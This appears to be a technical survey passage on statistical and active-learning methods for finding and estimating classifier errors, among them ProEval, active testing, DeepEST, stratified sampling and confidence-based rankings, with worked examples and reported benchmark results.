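Suppose five earlier models have answered three questions. Models 1 and 2 failed question 1, models 1 and 2 failed question 2, and models 1 and 3 failed question 3. Every question starts with a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.30. A new model then fails question 1. With a noise term of 0.05, the estimates become:

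| Question | Covariance with question 1 | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The new model will probably fail question 2, because the earlier models that failed question 1 also failed question 2. Its result on question 3 is almost as uncertain as before.

This kind of prior needs other models' graded results on exactly the same inputs. That is realistic for a standard set of test questions, where the answers are already known and the remaining work is to run the new model and grade its replies. For a pool of unlabelled images, other models' results could be graded only if someone had already labelled the images. Where no such results exist, Huang and colleagues base the covariances on embeddings of the questions, so that questions with similar meanings have related scores. They can also tune the embeddings on other models' results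 from other tests.

### Choosing the most uncertain likely failure

ProEval's rule for finding failures in a fixed pool has two parts. It first keeps the inputs for which

mean + β × standard deviation ≥ λ

where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β controls how much benefit of the doubt to give. Among these, it picks the input with the highest variance. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0, only question 2 qualifies in the example. With β at 0.1, question 3 reaches 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.54, or 0.54, so it qualifies too, and the rule picks it because it is more uncertain.

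A searcher with one check left who wanted only to count failures would choose question 2. Huang and colleagues' rule skips some likely failures to map the region where the model fails. Like Thompson sampling, it does not depend on how many checks remain.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 checks per run. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tests used embeddings, either unmodified or tuned.

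| Selection from a fixed pool | StrategyQA: checks that found failures | GSM8K: checks that found failures |
|---|---|---|
| ProEval, untuned embeddings | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| ProEval, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 28.0% |
| Random | 17.3% | 7.0% |

The rule found about three times as many failures as random selection on StrategyQA and four times as many on GSM8K. It found the first failure after 3 or 4 checks, compared with 9 to 12 for random selection. In these tests, tuning the embeddings on other models' past results did not improve the search for failures.

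The failures ProEval found were somewhat more alike than those found by random selection. On a combined measure of variety from 0 to 1, ProEval scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and random selection scored 0.59 on both sets. Most of the difference came from similar wording or meaning, since both methods found failures in about the same number of topics.

In the fixed pool, Huang and colleagues compared their rule only with random selection, not with checking the model's least confident answers first or checking the questions that most other models had failed. The results show that the rule is much better than chance, but not that this improvement requires a Gaussian process.

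### Generating new inputs

ProEval can also write new test questions. One version picks likely failures from the pool and has a second language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a harder question using them as examples. Another version also assigns a topic chosen by a bandit algorithm, so that the new questions don't all resemble the examples.

| How the new questions were written | StrategyQA style: failures | GSM8K style: failures |
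|---|---|---|
| From likely failures, untuned embeddings | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| From likely failures, tuned embeddings | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| From likely failures with a set topic, untuned | 26.0% | 31.3% |
| From likely failures with a set topic, tuned | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| No guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| From randomly chosen examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Random topic only | 20.0% | 5.3% |

On mathematics, every guided version found about three to four times as many failures as writing questions without guidance. On StrategyQA the benefit was uneven, and one guided version did worse than no guidance. The choice of examples mattered. Examples chosen as likely failures led to 40.3% and 27.7%, while random examples led to 22.3% and 6.3%.

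The advantage was more consistent when Huang and colleagues changed the models. With five other question writers, guided versions found failures on 24–43% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 7–15% without guidance. When GPT-5 was the model under test, the best guided version found failures on 18.9% of these questions, compared with 5.1% without guidance. The corresponding rates for mathematics questions were 20.5% and 3.2%.

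The question writer also supplies the answer key, so a wrong key could make a correct reply look like a failure. The researchers solved 80 of the generated questions and found the key wrong on eight. On five of those, Gemini 2.5 Flash had given the same wrong answer and passed. It had given a different wrong answer on two and the right answer through faulty reasoning on one. In this small sample, errors in the key therefore led to more missed failures than false ones.

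Generated questions can reveal weaknesses that the examples in a pool don't expose, but they don't help someone correct the predictions already made on that pool.

### Estimation, and the risk of unrelated models

The same Gaussian process can estimate a model's overall failure rate by averaging its mean predictions for all the inputs, checked or not. ProEval picks the checks that most reduce the uncertainty of that average. The choice doesn't depend on the results of earlier checks, so the searcher can plan a whole batch in advance. ProEval used other models' results on the same questions as the prior. With 1% of the questions checked, its estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.6 on a set of law questions, while estimates from random checks were off by 4.0 and 6.3 points. The method was also more accurate on both sets than importance weighting, which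 corrects for unequal chances of selection.

This accuracy depends on the new model failing in the same places as the old ones. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller and weaker model, failed in different places, and ProEval's estimate of its failure rate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random checks. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues built the prior from only two other models, trying every pair. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best.

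Their remedy is to cluster models by their results on other tests, use only models from the new model's cluster, and give no estimate if there are fewer than three. In 78 trials, the method gave no estimate 17 times, and its average error on the rest was 2.74 points. But using every other model, without clustering, gave estimates in all 78 trials with an average error of 2.77 points. Clustering did lower the median error slightly, from 1.31 to 1.09 points.

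The measured harm was to estimation, but a misleading prior could misdirect a search for errors in the same way. Suppose the prior for the example pool were built from the results of other classifiers that had also seen only black dogs in training. Those classifiers would probably mislabel the white dogs too, so group C would have a high error probability from the outset and the search could start there. Classifiers trained on dogs of every colour would label the same images correctly, so a prior built from their results would give group C a low error probability.

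## Checking a random sample, or one drawn with known probabilities

All the searches so far rely on an assumption about where the errors are, based on the classifier's confidence, a grouping of the inputs or the results of other models. If that assumption is wrong, the search can miss a whole group of errors. A random audit avoids this dependence by giving every input in the pool the same chance of selection, so its results support claims about the whole pool, including the inputs nobody checked.

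### What a random sample can guarantee

The share of errors in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the pool's error rate, meaning that it would be right on average if the searcher could repeat the draw many times. A single draw may still be far off. The typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is

√[ R(1 − R) ÷ n × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1) ]

where R is the overall error rate, n is the number of checks and N is the size of the pool. In the example pool, the standard error is 12 percentage points for ten checks and 5 points for 40. Someone who doesn't know R can use the sample's error rate instead. In large samples, an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

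This interval breaks down when the sample contains no errors. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, note that this happens regularly in small samples, and that the interval then shrinks to a single point. Another calculation still gives a limit. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random checks find no errors is about (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

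(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small. A searcher who finds no errors in 300 random checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Three hundred error-free checks chosen by a search would not support that statement, because the unchecked inputs might be quite different.

The limit is most useful for accurate classifiers. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a network that was wrong on 0.95% of 10,000 handwritten digits. With a low budget, random sampling found no errors in 18 of 30 runs, so the estimated accuracy in those runs was 100%. At that error rate, about 62% of random samples of 50 would contain no errors. The 3 ÷ n rule would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below about 6%.

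The limit applies only to the pool as a whole. If the classifier is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of a large pool, 300 random checks still have a 22% chance of including none of that group.

A random sample is much less likely to miss a larger group. In the example pool, ten random checks miss group C entirely one time in three, and 25 checks miss it less than 5% of the time. Uncertainty ranking misses it at every budget up to 40, because it places all of group A first. However, random checking has a low yield. Forty random checks find 8 errors on average, while 40 checks by uncertainty ranking find all 10 of the errors in A.

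### Why a searched sample overstates the error rate

A search picks inputs that the classifier seems likely to have gotten wrong, so its sample usually has a higher error rate than the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, discuss the same problem in training, where actively chosen examples do not represent the population. In the example pool, even the first ten checks under uncertainty ranking give an estimated error rate of 25%, above the true 20%.

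The searcher can correct this if each input had a known chance of selection. An error that had a 1 in 2 chance of entering the sample counts as two errors, and one that had a 1 in 18 chance counts as 18:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1 ÷ selection probability over the errors found) ÷ N

Suppose the searcher suspects pale animals and draws five of the ten images in C at random, plus five of the other 90. On average, the sample contains 4 errors from C and 0.67 from elsewhere. Its raw error rate is 47%, but the weighted count is 4 × 2 + 0.67 × 18 = 20 errors, the true total. This plan finds more than twice as many errors as ten random checks, and its standard error is only slightly higher, at 13 points instead of 12.

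The correction requires every input to have some chance of selection. With a budget of 40, uncertainty ranking selects the 40 images in A with probability 1 and all the others with probability 0. No weighting of the answers from A can then reveal how many errors are in B and C.

### Sampling to find errors and sampling to measure them

To find as many errors as possible, a searcher who needn't learn from the answers checks the inputs with the highest p(x). To measure the error rate, Sawade and colleagues prove that the searcher should instead draw inputs at random with probability proportional to

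√[ p(x)(1 − 2R) + R² ]

The expression under the root is the average squared distance between an input's outcome and the overall rate, R. An error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, so their squared distances from R are (1 − R)² and R². Weighting these by their probabilities, p and 1 − p, gives p(1 − R)² + (1 − p)R², which simplifies to p(1 − 2R) + R².

At R = 0.2, an input with an error probability of 0.30 gets a score of √0.22, and one with 0.05 gets √0.07. The classifier is six times as likely to be wrong on the first, but the searcher should draw it only 1.8 times as often. Inputs with low error probabilities still need checking because there may be many of them, and a few unexpected errors among them would change the total. At R = 0.5, the formula gives every input the same chance.

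Sawade and colleagues derived this formula for large samples drawn with replacement, and for an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the pool. The best rule is slightly different for other estimates. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) sample in proportion to p(x) when they estimate accuracy. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend sampling in proportion to the square root of the average squared loss, which is √p(x) for error counts.

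The next table compares these rules for a budget of 100 checks and a very large pool with the same mix of groups as the example pool. The middle columns are for a searcher who knows each group's true error rate, and the last column is for one who relies on the classifier's confidence.

| Selection probability proportional to | Errors found, true rates known | Standard error, true rates known | Standard error, using confidence |
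|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 20 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| p | 45 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| √p | 32 | 3.3 points | 4.3 points |
| √[p(1 − 2R) + R²] | 29 | 3.7 points | 4.1 points |

Sampling in proportion to p finds more than twice as many errors as random sampling but estimates the error rate no more precisely. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x) ÷ (selection probability) over the pool, which is the same under both rules. Sampling in proportion to √p minimizes this sum.

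All three rules do worse than random sampling when they rely on confidence. They rarely draw images from C, so an error found there gets a very large weight. The estimates remain unbiased, or nearly so for the last rule, but they vary more from one sample to the next.

Sawade and colleagues tested a spam filter on newer emails than those in its training data. Checking 70 chosen labels gave about as precise an estimate of the filter's error rate as checking 200 random ones. With a naive Bayes classifier, which made some mistakes with extreme confidence, checking random labels gave a more precise estimate than checking chosen ones.

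The best allocation changes again if the searcher wants to estimate every group's error rate. Ji and colleagues show that the number of checks in a group should then be proportional to √[share of the pool × error rate × (1 − error rate)]. Of ten checks in the example pool, about five would go to A, three to B and two to C.

### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues use a surrogate model to choose the selection probabilities and update it during the test. Their method, active testing, repeats four steps:

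1. Use the surrogate to estimate the expected loss on each unchecked input. For accuracy, this is the probability that the prediction is wrong.
2. Draw one input at random, with probability proportional to that estimate.
3. Get its label, and record the loss and the probability of the draw.
4. Refit the surrogate with the new label, if computing time allows.

The estimated error rate is the average of the losses after multiplying each by a weight. For check number m out of a budget of B, the weight is

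1 + (N − B) ÷ (N − m) × [ 1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ]

where q is the probability of the draw. If all the remaining inputs have the same chance, the weight is 1. For the first of ten checks in a pool of 100, an input with twice the average chance has a weight of 0.55, and one with half the average chance has a weight of 1.91. If the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

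In tests on image classifiers, active testing matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most of these tests measured a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily, but the savings on CIFAR-10 were similar when the tests measured accuracy.

That last result can be consistent with the calculation for sampling in proportion to p. Kossen and colleagues compared median squared errors, which can improve even if occasional large errors keep the average the same. They also set a minimum selection probability for every input, which makes the sampling more even and limits the weights.

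The choice of surrogate greatly affected the estimates. For one network trained on only 250 clothing pictures, choosing checks by the network's own uncertainty gave less precise estimates than random sampling. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, gave the best estimates of any surrogate tried. Kossen and colleagues think it did well because it made different mistakes from the network, which helped it identify where the network was wrong. They advise against relying on the classifier's own uncertainty unless there is good reason to trust it.

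### Active testing of language models

Refitting a language-model surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoid this by giving the surrogate a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt and then leaving it unchanged. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose test questions for the 70-billion-parameter version.

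On four text-classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech, the median reduction in estimation error was 32% compared with random sampling. This result is for estimates of log loss, which grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A few confident mistakes can dominate log loss, so looking for them may help more than it would when estimating a plain error rate.

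The surrogate can also replace the tested model when choosing inputs, so the tested model needs to run only on the chosen ones. This saves computing but loses information about where the two models disagree. The method still worked well in the tests.

A person who runs active testing only once needs to know how far to trust the result. To estimate this, Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses many times and measure how much the average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time. The resampling doesn't account for how each draw depends on earlier ones, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

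Berrada and colleagues tried averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool, as ProEval does. With their fixed, low-compute surrogate, this usually gave much worse estimates than weighting.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a second model's labels to estimate the classifier's error rate, without the second model's mistakes biasing the estimate. In the simplest version, they take the share of the pool where the two models disagree and add a correction from the checked inputs. The correction is the weighted average rate of real errors minus the weighted average rate of disagreements.

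Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on exactly the ten images in C, giving an estimated error rate of 10%. It misses 12 errors in A and B and wrongly flags two real cats, so the average gap over the pool is (12 − 2) ÷ 100, or 10%. Adding this gap to the estimate gives the true rate of 20%. With 100 random checks in a large pool with this mix, the standard error would fall from 4.0 to 3.6 points. The gain depends on how well the disagreements match the errors, and a poor second model can make the estimate less precise.

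### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues wanted one set of checks to expose many errors and still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Their method, DeepEST, picks the first input to check at random. It picks each later input by a guided draw with probability 0.8 and by a random draw with probability 0.2. The guided draws favour inputs with low confidence, high surprise adequacy or a combination of the two.

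After each check, DeepEST calculates

estimated error rate = [ errors found earlier + (1 ÷ q if this check finds an error, otherwise 0) ] ÷ N

where q is the overall probability of drawing that input, including both kinds of draw. The final estimate is the average over all the checks, with the first counting simply as 1 or 0.

The table gives results for 200 checks from 10,000 images, averaged over 30 runs. The "combined" version uses both confidence and the distance-based surprise score DSA. The last two columns show DeepEST's mean squared estimation error divided by that of random sampling, so a value below 1 means DeepEST was more precise.

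| Network and images | Accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Squared error ratio: confidence | Squared error ratio: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
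| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On every network, the confidence version found the most errors but estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling. The combined version found fewer errors than the confidence version, but it estimated accuracy more precisely than random sampling on three of the five networks. Guerriero and colleagues did not compare DeepEST with uncertainty ranking, so the table doesn't show how many errors a searcher gives up to get an unbiased estimate.

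The random draws keep the estimate unbiased, but they can make it very unstable. Suppose the guided draws in the example pool never pick group C. After five checks, each image in C has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 95, or about 0.002, of being drawn next. If DeepEST draws one and it is misclassified, the formula counts it as 475 errors in a pool of 100. That adds about 48 percentage points to the final estimate from ten checks. Such draws are rare, and the estimate is usually too low without them.

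DeepEST would also be less likely than random checking to sample anything from group C. On average, only 2.8 of its ten checks would be random, so it would sample from the group about a quarter of the time, compared with two-thirds for ten random checks.

### A replication on language models for code

*DeepSample* (2024) compared DeepEST with other sampling methods, mostly on image classifiers. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, June 2026) tested whether the findings held for language models that classify computer code. It used 17 fine-tuned models on three tasks: recognising pairs of code fragments that do the same thing (clones), finding security vulnerabilities, and finding code that its programmers had marked as needing repair (technical debt).

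They compared 13 sampling methods, running 12 of them with each of seven scores, including confidence, margin and three kinds of surprise adequacy. They repeated every combination 30 times at budgets from 50 to 800 checks. The table shows results for six methods with 200 checks, using confidence as the score where a method needs one. Estimation errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Estimation error: clones | Estimation error: debt | Estimation error: vulnerabilities | Errors found: clones | Errors found: debt | Errors found: vulnerabilities |
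|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCenterHT | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 42 | 80 | 76 |
| D²Strat | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 42 | 80 | 77 |
| Random | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 41 | 80 | 77 |
| Proportional to score | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 44 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 76 | 102 | 95 |
| RHC sampling | 9.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 83 | 102 | 92 |

KCenterHT and D²Strat estimated accuracy best across all tasks, scores and budgets. Both group inputs with similar scores into strata and sample at random within each stratum. They then weight each stratum's observed error rate by its share of the pool and add the results. Neither method found noticeably more errors than random sampling.

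Stratifying helps only if the strata have different error rates. In a large pool with the example's mix, dividing by confidence would leave the standard error for 100 checks at 4.0 points, because groups B and C would be in the same stratum. Dividing the pool into A, B and C would reduce it to 3.3 points.

DeepEST and RHC sampling, which also favours inputs with high scores, ranked highest for finding errors, but their estimates were two to four times as far off as those from random sampling. Sampling with replacement in proportion to the score found slightly more errors than random sampling, and its estimates were about as precise, which is roughly consistent with the earlier calculation for p.

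The results for finding errors largely agreed with those from image classifiers, but the results for estimation agreed only in part. In *DeepSample*, simple random sampling was often among the better methods, but Asgari and colleagues found it significantly worse than the two best stratified methods. Their advantage over it was small in absolute terms, at 0.1 to 0.6 points in the table.

DeepEST's poor estimates seem to conflict with its original results, where the version that combined scores was often more precise than random sampling. The difference may be partly because Asgari and colleagues guided it with one score at a time. Most of their models were also wrong on 25–58% of inputs, while Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST for rare errors. Its largest gains in precision came from networks that were wrong on about 1% of inputs.

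The best score also depended on the aim. Margin and confidence were the most reliable for finding errors, while two forms of surprise adequacy gave the most precise estimates overall.

### Splitting a budget between search and random checks

DeepEST pursues both aims by mixing the two kinds of draw throughout. The random share must be large enough to keep the weights from becoming extreme. Guerriero and colleagues set it at 20% and recommend tuning it for each new classifier.

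A searcher can also start with a random sample and use its errors to guide the rest of the search. With 40 checks in the example pool, the first 25 could be random, and these would include at least one white dog 91% of the time. If the searcher then checked all the similar images and used the remaining checks in A, they would find about 12 errors in total on average, compared with 10 for uncertainty ranking. The random sample would also give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of 7 percentage points.

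The searcher could also search first and then take a random sample of the inputs that remain. The error rate for the whole pool is then

[ errors found by the search + (number of unsearched inputs × error rate in the random sample) ] ÷ N

This estimate is unbiased no matter how the search chose its inputs, because the random sample only has to represent the inputs the search didn't check. If the first ten checks cover group C and the other 30 are random, the searcher finds 12 errors on average, and the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points. If all 40 checks are random, the searcher finds 8 errors on average, and the standard error is 4.9 points.

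Searching the wrong group first does little harm under this plan. If the first ten checks go to group A instead, the searcher finds 8.3 errors on average, and the standard error rises to 5.3 points.

The final sample also gives an upper limit on how many errors the search is likely to have missed. If the searcher checks 60 random predictions from a large remaining pool and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the pool is wrong. This holds only if they fix the number of checks in advance, rather than continuing until they find 60 correct predictions in a row.

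## How well confidence points to errors

Ranking predictions by uncertainty requires no work beyond checking labels, so a search that uses earlier results to choose which label to check next is worthwhile only if it finds more errors with the same number of checks. If most errors are among the least confident predictions, such a search can improve little on the ranking.

### Three measures of a ranking

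The most direct measure is the number of errors found with a given budget, but it depends heavily on the classifier's error rate. Finding 20 errors in 100 checks is no better than chance if the classifier is wrong on 20% of the pool, but twenty times better than chance if it is wrong on 1%.

Another measure is the number of distinct error clusters. Zhang and colleagues ran misclassified inputs through a separate feature extractor and grouped those with similar features. To test whether the errors in a cluster shared a cause, they retrained classifiers on 85% of one cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while accuracy on other clusters rose by only 16 to 32 points.

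The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The example pool has 20 wrong and 80 right predictions, which make 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong prediction has lower confidence in 500 of these pairs and ties in 800, so the AUROC is (500 + 400) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.56.

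AUROC also determines how far down the queue the average error lies. Ahead of it, on average, are half of the other errors and a fraction 1 − AUROC of the right predictions. With an error rate of R, that makes

share of the pool ahead of the average error ≈ R ÷ 2 + (1 − R)(1 − AUROC)

At an error rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.9, the average error lies 12% of the way down the queue, compared with 50% in a random order.

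Predicting the yield of a particular budget takes a further assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose a pool of 10,000 predictions contains 500 errors, and the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. Then 500 checks find roughly this many errors:

| AUROC | Errors found in 500 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 85 |
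| 0.8 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 230 |

Checking labels in order of confidence, when confidence has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting errors, finds nine times as many errors as checking at random. It still misses more than half of the 500 errors, all of which a perfect order would find with the same number of checks.

### Fifteen selection rules compared

In early tests on images, *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, 2019) found that uncertainty scores were strong at picking out misclassified pictures. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is much broader. It covers 13 models and adds to the 22 classification settings eight that involve predicting a car's steering angle from camera images. It tests 1,640 combinations of rule, setting and budget, leaving out five rules in the steering settings because they don't apply there.

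Thirteen of the settings used ordinary test data. In the other 17, half of the pool had shifted away from the training data in one of five ways:

- corruption, such as blurred images
- adversarial changes
- the passage of time, as when the apps were newer than those used in training
- a different but related source
- a different mix of classes

The table gives averages over the four budgets, which come to 125 checks. The digit and film-review columns cover only the ordinary test data.

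| Rule | Errors: all 22 classification settings | Clusters: all 22 | Errors: digits | Clusters: digits | Errors: film reviews | Clusters: film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 10.2 | 61 | 10.7 | 121 | 2.2 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 6.9 | 61 | 9.7 | 64 | 2.7 |
| Random | 16 | 2.7 | 4 | 0.9 | 20 | 3.4 |

DSA, the distance-based surprise score, was in the best statistical group in 21 of 22 settings for finding errors and in 12 for finding clusters. DeepGini came second for errors, finding nearly four times as many as random checks. DSA and DeepGini found the same number of errors on handwritten digits, so DSA's lead comes from the other data. On Android apps from the same period as the training data, DSA found 91 errors, DeepGini 38 and random checks fewer than one.

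The film reviews have only two categories, so the predicted one always has a probability of at least 0.5, and a calibrated classifier is never more than 50% likely to be wrong about a review. DeepGini found errors in 51% of its checks on this dataset, which is about as well as any ranking by confidence could do.

DSA found errors in 96% of its checks on the same reviews. This is surprisingly high, because anyone who could pick out such reviews without labels could improve the classifier by reversing its answers on them. With budgets of 500 to 1,000 on one of these networks, DSA still found 610 errors in an average of 750 checks. The training data may contain that much information the classifier failed to use. But DSA did worse than plain confidence in Weiss and Tonella's tests, so it makes sense to try it on a few labels before using it for the whole budget.

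Finding more errors did not always mean finding more kinds of error. On film reviews, DSA found six times as many errors as random checks but fewer clusters. DAT found the most clusters there, 6.9, from only 33 errors. It picks uncertain inputs from among those that resemble the training data and draws at random from the rest. Some cluster counts look unreliable. For one Android network, the results list an average of 0.25 errors and 4.25 clusters for random checks, which is impossible. Leaving out that network barely changes the averages.

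The rules ranked in much the same order under all five kinds of shift, and DSA always found the most errors. The number of clusters that each rule's errors fell into was less stable. On a pool of digits that included adversarial images, every DSA check found an error, but the errors fell into only 6.8 clusters, compared with 16.5 for DeepGini and 11.3 for random checks.

Models that predict steering angles give no confidence score to rank by. The best rule for this task picked images that activated as many neurons as possible. It found 66 large steering mistakes on average, while random checks found 38.

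### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

A prediction can be doubtful because the input lies between two classes or is unlike anything in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that most rankings detect only one of these kinds of doubt and miss errors of the other kind. Their method, DuFP, measures both and, like DATIS, uses the labelled training data.

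DuFP first finds how far an input lies from nearby training examples of each class, in the network's last internal layer. It converts each distance r into a density, which is proportional to 1 ÷ rᵈ in a space of d dimensions. Two scores follow:

ambiguity = probability of the strongest competing class ÷ probability of the predicted class

atypicality = 1 ÷ density of the predicted class around the input

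The probabilities in the first score come from the densities and the class sizes, not from the classifier's own output. The method takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and ranks the inputs by a weighted average of the two. Ambiguity usually gets a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, the classes are equally large, and the classifier labels two images "cat". The first image lies 1 unit from the nearby cats and 1 unit from the nearby dogs, so its ambiguity is 1. The second lies 5 units from the cats and 10 from the dogs, so its ambiguity is (5 ÷ 10)², or 0.25. But the second is 25 times as atypical, because it is five times as far from the cats. A ranking by ambiguity alone would put the second image far behind the first, even though the second looks little like either animal.

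Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods, 22 of which could rank a whole pool. They used ordinary, corrupted and partly adversarial versions of each of four image datasets and two text datasets. DuFP gave the best ranking in 14 of the 18 tests and the second best in the other four.

They scored each ranking by how early it reached the errors. On the ordinary data, where the error rates are known, the formula for the average error's position converts those scores into AUROCs:

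| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 19.7% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.6% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | 11.2% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AG News (news topics) | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Confidence alone is a good guide to errors on all six. DuFP improves on it noticeably for clothing and encyclopedia entries but hardly at all for photographs. Its average gain over confidence across all 18 tests was 5.8%, but about two-thirds of that came from three tests that used small images with adversarial changes. In the other 15, the average gain was about 2%.

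Most of the newer methods did no better than the simple scores. Across all the tests, margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 6.3 for Bao and colleagues' method of averaging over neighbours and 7.9 for a version of DATIS without its step for removing similar inputs. DuFP did better, with an average rank of 1.2. Averaging over neighbours helped on the adversarial clothing images but hurt on the ordinary ones.

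Surprise adequacy did very well in Zhang and colleagues' tests but came out close to chance in Li and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues picked the most surprising inputs, while Li and colleagues picked a set of inputs that covered a wide range of surprise values, including low ones. Li and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of how well ranking by surprise finds errors.

### Inputs that defeat confidence

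Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had reported promising results only from simple scenarios. Inputs that the classifier gets right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence are especially problematic for uncertainty ranking.

Uncertainty ranking can waste checks on inputs that the classifier labels correctly but with low confidence. Suppose someone adds ten blurry photographs of cats to the example pool, and the classifier labels them all correctly with confidence 0.55. A searcher using uncertainty ranking with a budget of ten would check only these photographs and find no errors. The searcher would not reach inputs that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence, like the white dogs, because they come later in the ranking.

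Adversarial changes can produce many confident errors at once. In Li and colleagues' tests, half of the inputs in each adversarial pool were altered. On the three datasets of small images, ranking inputs by confidence was no better, or barely better, at finding errors than a random order. It still worked well on the larger photographs and on both text datasets.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with adversarial digits. About half of that pool was misclassified, and DeepGini found errors in 118 of 125 checks, compared with 61 for random checks. The two studies used different datasets and different measures. Zhang and colleagues checked only the first 1% or so of the queue, which is the part that matters more on a small budget, while Li and colleagues scored all of it. If the classifier is very unsure about some altered images and very sure about others, the front of the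 queue can be full of errors even though the ranking as a whole is no better than chance.

A low score on shifted data can also be partly due to the number of errors. Li and colleagues' measure is 1 minus the share of the pool ranked ahead of the average error, so the best possible score falls as errors become more common. If 60% of a pool is misclassified, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.70. A drop in score between the ordinary and corrupted versions of a dataset therefore doesn't prove that confidence became less informative.

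### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a text into categories described in a prompt. A user can then estimate the model's confidence in several ways. Some services reveal the probability the model gave the word it chose as the label. Otherwise, the user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

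*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these sources on classifying film reviews on two scales, questions by topic, and products by relevance to a search. The table gives the average AUROC for two models from early 2025, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The service used to access Claude did not provide word probabilities.

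| Source of confidence | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Stated for the two best guesses | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

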